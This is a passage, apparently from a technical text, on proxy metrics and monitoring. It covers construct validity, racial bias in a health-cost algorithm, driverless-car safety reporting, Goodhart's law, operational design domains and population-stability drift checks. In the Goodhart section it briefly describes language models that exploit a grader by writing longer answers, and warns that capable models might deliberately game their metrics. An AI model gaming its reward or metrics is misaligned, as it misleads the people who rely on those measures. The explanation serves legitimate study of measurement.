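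Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied measurement theory to the fairness of computer systems and divided construct validity into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of ranking algorithms, words most of them as plain questions. Applied to late payments as a measure of affordability, they look like this:

- Face validity: does the measure look plausible? Few people would object to late payments as a sign of unaffordable loans.
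- Content validity: do people have a coherent understanding of the concept, and does the metric cover all of it? This one leaves out the skipped meals and everything after month twelve.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same concept? The lender could survey borrowers, or count how many take out a second loan to repay the first.
- Discriminant validity: what else does it capture? If the lender hires more debt collectors, fewer borrowers fall behind, but the loans are no more affordable.
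- Predictive validity: is it related to other things that the concept should influence? A month of unaffordable loans should later produce more bankruptcies.
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what people already know? Late payments should rise with unemployment.
- Consequential validity: what follows from using it? The software could improve the metric by declining everyone with an irregular income, and seasonal workers would lose access to credit.

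*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that developers use to grade other models' output. It treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. For example, a missed payment usually means money trouble for someone on a monthly salary, but for a fishing crew paid at the end of the season, it may only mean that the season is not over.

### Health-care costs in place of health needs

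A proxy can pass the usual statistical checks and still fail badly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates they cite. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. At the hospital they studied, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

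The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the later outcomes, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They took Black and White patients with the same score and compared what happened to them in the following year. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome that matters, the score is unbiased in this sense when

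$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The answer depends on which outcome is used for $Y$. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5 percent they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Their health differed widely, however. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol at the same scores.

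Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore give a sick Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

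To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Real software probably could not achieve such a large increase, because the swaps relied on patients' health in the year the score was meant to predict.

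In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models using the same data and training method, changing only the target. The table shows what patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores accounted for.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
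| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These targets are all defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the bias, but the reduction may overstate how much better the new scores reflected health need. If the new target included the same count of chronic conditions, some of the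 reduction would be expected simply because the system was trained to predict that count. Blood pressure would have been a more independent check. The count is also a proxy for health that includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may miss illness among people who seldom see a doctor.

Later research has used the case to look for checks that need less data and for other causes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. That would make such a check practical for many organisations, although it can compare only outcomes that somebody has recorded. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs instead. For example, distance from a clinic may help predict low costs because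 people who live far away go less often, but that does not mean they are healthier. Adding distance could make a model better at predicting costs and worse at identifying need.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a well-measured and reliable indicator of how much care people use. This criticism is fair for checks that look only at overall prediction. But testing convergent validity separately for each group would have revealed the problem, and comparing Black and White patients' blood pressure at equal scores is essentially such a test.

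The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose branch staff phone some borrowers on day 60 to remind them to pay, but not others. The borrowers who get a call will fall 90 days behind less often, even if both groups find the loan equally hard to afford. A score trained on those records would reflect who gets phone calls. Comparing late payments with predicted late payments would not detect this, but a survey of borrowers with equal scores might.

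### Counting the times a driver takes over

Since 2014, companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, warns against using the count to compare companies, although readers can easily take it as a measure of how safe a car is.

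Disengagement rates depend heavily on where a company tests its cars. Suppose the software needs a driver to take over once in 10,000 miles on freeways and 10 times in 10,000 miles downtown. A company that does 90 percent of its testing on freeways and the rest downtown would report 1.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles. A company with the same software that does 90 percent of its testing downtown and the rest on freeways would report 9.1, nearly five times as many.

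The count also depends on when the safety driver decides to act. A cautious driver takes over early, sometimes when the car would have handled the situation safely. If a company told its drivers to wait longer, its figures would improve while its tests became more dangerous. Companies also did not have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, so the metric was unavailable once the cars went into service.

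The California DMV has now dropped disengagement reports as a measure. It announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV's text of the rules requires these reports monthly, along with miles driven and cases where a driverless car gets stuck, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Companies must also report hard braking.

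The new count should depend less on how cautious the driver is, but it requires a judgement about causes. If a car with no faulty parts misreads a police officer's hand signal, the manufacturer has to decide whether that was a "degradation" or whether the driver was being careful. The rules close one loophole by requiring a company to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) describe effective safety metrics for whole automated vehicles as an area of active research in *What's Really Different with AI?*. Underwriters' overrides have a similar weakness as a measure of the lender's errors, since they also depend on when a person chooses to step in.

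### One norm inside a good average

A company can have a good overall crash record while its cars repeatedly break one specific rule. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. The school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 illegal passes that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

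Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, says that no collisions resulted from this behaviour, so a metric based on collisions would have registered none of the 20 passes of stopped school buses. A count of passes per mile would hardly have been better. GovTech reported that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and 20 passes over that distance is less than one per 5 million miles. A more useful denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus, because 20 failures in 200 encounters would be much more alarming than 20 in 20,000.

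Twenty passes without a collision are too few to show that Waymo's cars can pass a bus safely. If each pass carried a 14 percent chance of hitting someone, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no collisions in 20 passes. By the school district's account, one car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. A car that rarely crashes may still be safer than a human driver even if it sometimes passes a bus, because collisions are what injure people.

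Waymo said in its filing that the fault was in software released from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November. But the school district reported another illegal pass of a school bus on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, and the NTSB is investigating one from 12 January 2026. The share of cars with updated software would have been a poor measure of whether they stopped for buses.

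Waymo's later recalls also concern particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, but the traffic code already requires cars to stop for school buses. An organisation can keep a separate count of violations for each norm it already knows about. The lender needs a separate metric for loans in a state where it has no licence, because it could make them for years without affecting the share of borrowers who pay late.

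### How a good proxy goes bad

A proxy can also work well at first and then deteriorate because people rely on it. Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant later identified four mechanisms behind it, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them.

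The mildest is selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart. Suppose an applicant's score is their true creditworthiness plus a random error. True creditworthiness averages 650 with a standard deviation of 40, the error averages zero with a standard deviation of 30, and both follow a normal distribution. Write $M$ for the score and $G$ for true creditworthiness. The best estimate of $G$ for an applicant with a given score is

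$$E[G \mid M] = 650 + \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 30^2}(M - 650)$$

For a score of 750, this gives 714. By choosing people with high scores, the lender also chooses people whose scores contain errors in their favour, and on average 36 of those 100 extra points are luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark each score down. The lender makes much the same correction if it sets its cut-off by how often past borrowers with each score repaid.

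Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between a measure and the value it stands for no longer holds. Among most applicants, those with longer credit histories may repay more reliably. But a lender that favours the very longest histories will lend to many people who are about to retire and whose incomes may soon fall. This is harder to anticipate than noise because data from ordinary applicants contain little information about extreme ones. It is one reason to monitor inputs for drift, even though drift is only a proxy for failure.

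In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Borrowers with savings accounts may fall behind on payments less often because people with steady incomes tend to open them. If the lender opened a $10 savings account for every borrower, their incomes would be no steadier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models that developers train against an automated grader. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the grader may learn to reward length, and the model then produces longer answers that are no better.

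Adversarial Goodhart is the deliberate gaming of a metric. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 loans are heading for 90 days late, and that staff bonuses depend on keeping the share of loans that get there below 6 percent. Staff refinance 30 of the 80 loans on day 85, which resets their days late to zero. The metric then shows 5 percent, although 8 percent of the borrowers are in trouble. An automated system may also learn to game its metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models in its 2022 experiments because they were not powerful enough, but warned that more capable models might do it and that its results might then no longer apply.

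### When optimising a proxy does harm

In the noise example, the lender gets less than the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better borrower. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when that stops being true, using the same simple model, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. The result can change if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher metric goes with a lower goal among the highest values of the metric.

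Suppose a credit bureau mixes up some people's files, giving a few applicants extremely high scores unrelated to their own credit, and that ten percent of these applicants fall behind on payments.

| | Score 760 to 799 | Score 800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with correct files | 5,000 | 200 |
| Of these, fall behind | 100 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Borrowers with mixed-up files | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, fall behind | 5 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
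| Share of all who fall behind | 2.1% | 5.5% |

Among borrowers with correct files, a higher score is still better. But excellent borrowers are rare, so mixed-up files make up half of the top band, and the lender does worse there than in the band below. Raising the cut-off to 800 after a bad year would therefore make things worse. The correlation between score and repayment across all applicants would probably not reveal this problem, because the top band is so small. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly warns that tests that don't detect nonlinear effects can miss this danger before a system goes into use.

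Such models often assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and proposes formal definitions for effects of different strength. This makes the theory more realistic, since real errors often have causes. In the hospital case, the error in using cost to represent need depended on access to care. The theory cannot supply the shape of the error's tail in a particular system, so the lender has to check true outcomes among its highest scorers. A score that looks too good is a reason to review the file.

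### Living with proxies

Organisations still need proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure, whereas costs are well recorded and easy to obtain. They consider the manufacturer's choice of costs reasonable, partly because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and their own solution was to use a better proxy.

Human judgement does not easily solve the problem either. Doctors had a large say in which patients joined the programme, and 19.2 percent of those who joined were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and the paper's test suggests the difference could be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. The doctors started from the software's scores and corrected little of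 the bias in them, so although proxies may be unavoidable, they still need to be checked.

One remedy is to pair a metric with another that gets worse when someone improves the first in the wrong way. The lender can reduce late payments by declining almost everyone, so it should also track its approval rate. It should count refinanced loans too, to catch staff who refinance loans to keep them from being recorded as late. California's new driving rules partly follow this approach. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain might have few collisions, but it would get stuck more often, and companies have to report both. Pairing works poorly when both metrics come from the same data. At the hospital, the software looked accurate overall and fair between Black and White patients, but both findings relied on costs.

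Random audits can catch problems that nobody thought to build a metric for. If staff have refinanced 30 of 1,000 loans to hide late payments, an auditor who examines 50 at random has about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one loan is bad, the chance is 5 percent. Random selection alone is therefore likely to miss rare failures. A car company that reviewed random minutes of driving would seldom see a stopped school bus, so it would do better to review every encounter with one.

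An organisation can also withhold a metric from the staff whose work it judges. Staff who do not know that the lender counts refinanced loans have no reason to hide them. But secrecy does not address noise or extremes, may not last once bonuses depend on the hidden number, and prevents honest staff from correcting a problem they cannot see. It may be better to publish what the lender checks but not which loans it will examine or when. Software developers can do something equivalent by leaving a measure out of training. The count of chronic conditions could expose the hospital software's bias because nobody had trained the software to predict it. Once developers add such a measure to the training target, they need a new one for checking.

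The most direct remedy is to measure the value itself from time to time, on a sample small enough to afford. Suppose the lender interviews 200 borrowers who have paid on time, and 30 of them say they went without food or medicine to do so. That is 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If 9,400 borrowers paid on time, between 940 and 1,880 of them are struggling with loans that the metric counts as successes. However, people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer. If the lender had to approach 400 borrowers to get its 200 interviews, the true share among the 400 could be anywhere from 7.5 percent, if none of the other 200 went without, to 57.5 percent, if all of them did. The lender would then learn more by persuading some of the missing 200 to answer than by interviewing another 200 willing people.

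## Measuring whether inputs and conditions are inside the envelope

The simplest way to check an application is to compare it with the written limits in the lender's envelope, such as the $15,000 maximum and the 30-day limit on proof of income. A robotaxi company can do the same with a map of the streets its cars may use.

Even these checks need a rule for missing data. If the proof of income has no date, the software cannot determine whether it is too old, so it should send the application to an underwriter. Treating a blank date as a pass would let through the cases the limit is meant to stop.

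### Combinations that separate limits miss

Suppose the lender's development data include monthly incomes from $1,000 to $12,000 and loans from $500 to $15,000. An applicant who earns $1,000 and asks for $15,000 passes both range checks, although nobody in the data with an income that low borrowed nearly that much. The aeroplane that stalled in a turn at a permitted speed had the same problem. A limit on the ratio of loan to income would catch this applicant, but only if someone thought to set one. With twenty inputs there are 190 pairs to consider, and some risky combinations involve three or more inputs.

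*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain (ODD) into a list of parameters with their ranges and a description of how the parameters affect one another. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), say experts can often state the ranges easily but find some of the connections almost impossible to define in advance.

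One alternative is to draw a boundary around past cases. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains every case and every straight line between two cases, like a rubber band stretched around pins. It can exclude the applicant who earns $1,000, but it also includes the gaps between groups of past cases. Suppose one branch lends about $2,000 to students in their early twenties and another lends about $12,000 to people near sixty. The hull includes forty-year-olds who want $7,000, a group the lender has never served.

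Christensen and colleagues tested this with invented data from two separate round regions. They scored each method by dividing the area its result shared with the true regions by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The hull scored 0.488, and their own method 0.855.

### Building the boundary from known cases

Their method starts from cases known to be inside the ODD and measures how close a new case is to each of them. It first puts all the inputs on comparable scales, so that dollars do not outweigh years. The closeness of a new case $x$ to known case $i$, which they call its local affinity, is

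$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right)$$

where $x_k$ is the new case's value on input $k$, $x_{ik}$ is the known case's value, and $w_{ik}$ is a width that determines how quickly affinity falls with distance. Identical cases have an affinity of 1. If the cases differ on only one input, affinity is 0.61 at one width, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

The method then combines the affinities to all $N$ known cases:

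$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a new applicant has an affinity of 0.3 to one past applicant and 0.4 to another, and practically none to anyone else. The combined score is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. Each similar case raises the score, which cannot exceed 1.

The widths also come from the data. The method measures the distance from each known case to its nearest neighbour and uses the median of these distances as its unit of length. A case with close neighbours gets a width large enough to bridge the gaps between them. An isolated case gets a much smaller width, so a single odd record adds only a small region to the ODD.

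Duplicate records would distort the score, because a past applicant with an affinity of 0.3 would contribute 0.51 if entered twice. The method merges records that are too close together for the measuring equipment to distinguish. If a case known to be outside the ODD scores above a set maximum, the method can also narrow the widths of the known cases that contribute most to that score until it is low enough. This works only for outside cases that someone has recorded, so an organisation still needs its written exclusions.

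### Calibrating the threshold on held-out cases

A new case counts as inside the ODD when $\alpha(x) \ge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 can be too low because affinities add up quickly in crowded data. Ten neighbours with an affinity of only 0.4 each give a score of 0.994. In one test with five inputs, Christensen and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86.4 percent of the points that were outside the ODD.

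An operator can set the threshold by deciding what share of valid cases the method may wrongly exclude. Suppose a lender sets aside 999 applications it knows to be inside its operational design domain (ODD) and allows the method to exclude 5 percent of valid applications. It builds the region from its other records, scores the 999 applications and uses the 50th-lowest score as its threshold. A new valid application is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 5 percent.

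In general, with $n$ held-out cases and a budget of $\varepsilon$ for wrongful exclusions, the threshold is the $k$th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon(n + 1) \rfloor$$

Statisticians call this split conformal calibration. It needs enough cases for $k$ to be at least 1, so a budget of 1 percent requires at least 99 cases. In tests with invented data and budgets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, the actual rate of wrongful exclusion stayed within half a percentage point of the budget. The method also excluded between 93.6 and 99.8 percent of the points outside the true regions, but the budget doesn't guarantee this because it limits only the exclusion of valid cases.

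The guarantee also assumes that new applications come from the same population as the 999. If the population changes, the share below the threshold can rise well above 5 percent, so the lender can use that share as a metric. If 120 of the next 1,000 applications fall below the threshold instead of about 50, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### A test on aircraft collision avoidance

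Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on two parts of an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid each other, one for vertical movement and one for horizontal. Both parts have a known ODD, so the researchers could check against it the region they had built from recorded flight states. They generated a million test points for each part. Half were spread evenly over the permitted ranges, widened by 10 percent, and half were close to recorded states.

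| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for a 10 percent exclusion budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Of the points accepted, share inside the known ODD | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Of the points inside the known ODD, share accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a point outside the known ODD, but it rejected 41 percent of the valid vertical points and 54 percent of the valid horizontal ones. These rates are consistent with the 10 percent budget because the budget covers only cases like those on record. The test points were spread across the whole ODD, including large parts that the recorded states never reached.

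This caution may be acceptable for an aircraft, but at the lender it would affect some people more than others. Applicants from a small group, such as recent immigrants with short credit files, have few close neighbours in the data, so the method would send them to underwriters more often even when they met every written condition. The lender could exclude 30 percent of such a group and still stay within a 5 percent limit overall. It should therefore calculate the exclusion rate for each group as well as for everyone together.

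In another test, the researchers removed all the vertical states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet in height and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. They then checked whether each method would treat held-out states from this region as inside the ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of them, and the new method accepted 4.2 percent. When the researchers supplied examples of the removed states as known outside cases, that figure fell to 0.55 percent. This is good evidence that the new method can exclude a gap in the data, at least when the gap is clearly defined.

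### Comparing this month's applicants with the development data

Checks on single applications can miss a change in the month's mix, such as a rise in the share of low scorers. Banks usually monitor the mix with the population stability index (PSI), which divides scores into $B$ bands and compares the share of people in each:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the development sample in band $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of current applicants in that band. When a band's share changes, the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so every change adds to the index. The calculation for the lender's three bands might look like this.

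| Score | Development sample | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 (declined) | 16% | 23% | 0.025 |
| 620 to 679 (sent to an underwriter) | 34% | 37% | 0.003 |
| 680 or more (approved) | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.050 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary PSI thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 requires investigation, and anything higher indicates a material change that may require a new model. Under this rule, the lender would do nothing about a PSI of 0.05, although the software now approves a fifth fewer applicants automatically and declines 23 percent instead of 16.

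PSI does not show the direction of the change either. It would also have been 0.05 if applicants had improved from this month's mix to the development sample's. The lender has to look at the bands to see whether its applicants have become riskier.

### How much the index moves by chance

Two random samples from the same population are never exactly alike, so PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people used the customary thresholds without considering how often they would raise false alarms or miss real changes. Both depend on the size of the samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the approximate behaviour of PSI when both samples come from the same population:

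$$\mathrm{PSI} \approx \left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

$N$ and $M$ are the sizes of the two samples, and $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-square variable with $B - 1$ degrees of freedom, a standard way to describe the total of squared chance deviations. With ten bands, it averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 5 percent of the time. Multiplying 9 and 16.9 by the factor in brackets gives the values below. The 5 percent critical value is the PSI that an unchanged population exceeds one time in twenty.

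| People in each sample | Average PSI with no change | 5 percent critical value | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Practically zero |

Under the customary rule, a lender with samples of 200 would investigate an unchanged population about one month in three. With samples of 10,000, the lender would take no action at a PSI of 0.05, even though that is about fifteen times the critical value.

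The formula is an approximation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated samples of 200 from unchanged populations and found that PSI exceeded the 5 percent critical value in 5.6 percent of them. They recommend at least 400 people in each sample and an expected count of at least five in every band.

They also measured how often the test detects a real change. When the average of a normally distributed quantity moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, the test detected it 32 percent of the time with samples of 200, 57 percent with 400 and 96 percent with 1,000. In the lender's example, a shift of this size would be a 15-point fall in normally distributed scores with an average of 680 and a standard deviation of 60. A lender with 200 applicants a month would miss such a shift more often than it detected it. It could combine several months of applicants, but would then detect a sudden change later.

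Potgieter and colleagues simulated the customary threshold of 0.25. They treated the development shares as exactly known, so only the current sample added chance variation. With ten bands and 50 borrowers, an unchanged population crossed the threshold 23.6 percent of the time, which would mean rebuilding a sound model. This matters in practice because banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

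They also simulated a moderate change, with a true index value of 0.10. The threshold of 0.25 signalled this change 54.6 percent of the time with 50 borrowers but only 0.03 percent of the time with 500. Because 0.10 is well below 0.25, the index was bound to fall below the threshold more often in the larger sample, though they present the second figure as a failure to detect change. The simulation shows that the same rule responds very differently to the same change depending on how many borrowers the bank has.

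### Deciding how much change is acceptable

Replacing the customary thresholds with critical values creates a different problem, because in large samples even very small changes can be statistically significant. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a development sample of 100,000 people, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size in which 50.5 percent are men. Under a standard statistical test, a change this large has only a 0.15 percent probability of arising by chance. The change is probably real, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of it.

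A statistically significant change is larger than chance would explain, but someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. Potgieter and colleagues make that decision part of the test. The organisation first states how far the share in any band may move, and the test then checks whether the change exceeds this tolerance by more than chance would explain. If the lender in the example allows 5 percentage points, two bands exceed the tolerance, with shares that moved by 7 and 10 points.

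A tolerance of this kind also limits the effect on losses. If the default rate within each band stays the same, a change of at most $\delta$ in each band's share can change the overall default rate by no more than $\delta$ times the sum of the bands' default rates. For example, a lender might expect default rates of 15, 7 and 2 percent in its three bands. These add up to 24 percent, so a tolerance of 5 points allows the overall rate to change by at most 1.2 points. The chief credit officer can judge whether a 1.2-point change is acceptable much more easily than whether a PSI of 0.10 is.

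Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest another measure, which they consider useful for people without statistical training. They take the smaller of the two shares in each band and add them up to find how far the distributions overlap. In the lender's case this is 16 + 34 + 40, or 90 percent, so 10 percent of applicants would have to move to a different band for the distributions to match. The measure still needs a threshold, and in small samples it falls below 100 percent by chance.

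Small bands need particular care. PSI becomes infinite if a band contains people in one sample and nobody in the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that even a sparse band can dominate the index and raise a false alarm. It gives the example of an income bracket that grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of bad borrowers. That growth adds only about 0.006 to PSI, far below a threshold of 0.10, but with ten bands and samples of 10,000 it alone is nearly twice the critical value.

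One solution is to merge small bands, and another is to use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two and so stays finite when a band is empty in one of them. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that, with samples of 200, it raised fewer false alarms than PSI (4.3 percent against 5.6 percent) but detected the quarter-deviation shift only 27 percent of the time. With samples of 1,000, both measures detected the shift equally often.

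There are many other options. For medical data alone, *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 metrics of data quality, 18 of which compare distributions. It provides decision trees for choosing among them and urges organisations to record the reasons for their choice, any thresholds, and how often they will run the check.

The lender should apply its chosen metric to each input as well as to the final score. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two changes can cancel out. If applicants become younger, which lowers their scores, but also earn more, which raises them, the scores may look stable although the lender is now serving different people. However, checking more inputs produces more false alarms. With 20 independent inputs and a 5 percent test on each, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed.

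### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong decisions

Out-of-distribution detection methods identify inputs unlike those a system was developed for. Most give each input a score for how unusual it is and raise a signal when the score passes a threshold. One simple method uses the distance from a new case to its fifth-nearest known case. Christensen and colleagues compared their own method with this and several others. Theirs performed about as well as the fifth-nearest distance with two inputs, but two of the other methods did slightly better with five. They say the main advantage of their method is that the same records always produce the same region, whatever order they arrive in, which makes it easier to defend to a safety regulator. They left out detectors based on neural networks because such a detector would need its own training and safety checks, including its own ODD.

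Correctly detecting an unfamiliar input does not show that the system will get it wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why, using the example of software that recognises traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the developers may have had too few pictures for the software to learn it. The software may also fail to learn a third sign because of how the developers trained it, even with enough pictures. Hodge and colleagues call all three signs out-of-distribution in a broad sense, but a detector that compares new pictures with the training data would have no basis for flagging the third.

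Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their method. The region it builds shows where data are plentiful, which may not be where operation is safe. The method counts unsafe conditions as inside if the records include them, and safe conditions as outside if the records lack them. If a lender had illegally made hundreds of loans in a fourth state, for example, the method would count applicants from that state as inside. The researchers also tested the method only on data from the same sources they used to build it, so it is unknown how well it performs after conditions change or when records are wrongly labelled.

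These arguments concern what a detector can determine. They do not establish how often unfamiliar inputs and wrong decisions occur together, which will differ from system to system. Suppose the lender later learns which of 10,000 decisions were wrong.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applicant | 9,120 | 380 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar applicant | 450 | 50 | 10% |

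The software is two and a half times as likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar applicant, so it makes sense to send these 500 people to an underwriter. But even if the underwriter decided every case correctly, the lender would avoid only 50 of its 430 wrong decisions, or 12 percent. The software would have judged the other 450 people correctly. A detector like this is useful for deciding who needs a second look, but it is a poor measure of how many errors the software makes.

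A change across a whole population can make scores misleading even when each applicant looks familiar. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months as high risk. A new credit provider then enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing purposes. Every potential customer gains an enquiry, and some now count as high risk although their ability to repay has not changed. A detector would probably not flag someone with three enquiries, because the development data contained many such people, but PSI calculated on the number of enquiries would rise sharply.

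Du Pisanie and colleagues say that measures of population stability cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how an attribute is measured, and that these measures do not show how either change affects the predictions. The lender has to investigate the cause, for example by checking which companies made the new enquiries. A test that detected only changes likely to raise the error rate would need some information about true outcomes, which the lender does not yet have.

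### When the system asks for help

Some systems can also refer uncertain cases to a person. The lender's software sends borderline scores to an underwriter, and a robotaxi may contact a remote assistant when it cannot determine what to do. A sudden rise in these requests can show that conditions have changed, even if nobody thought to measure the condition that changed.

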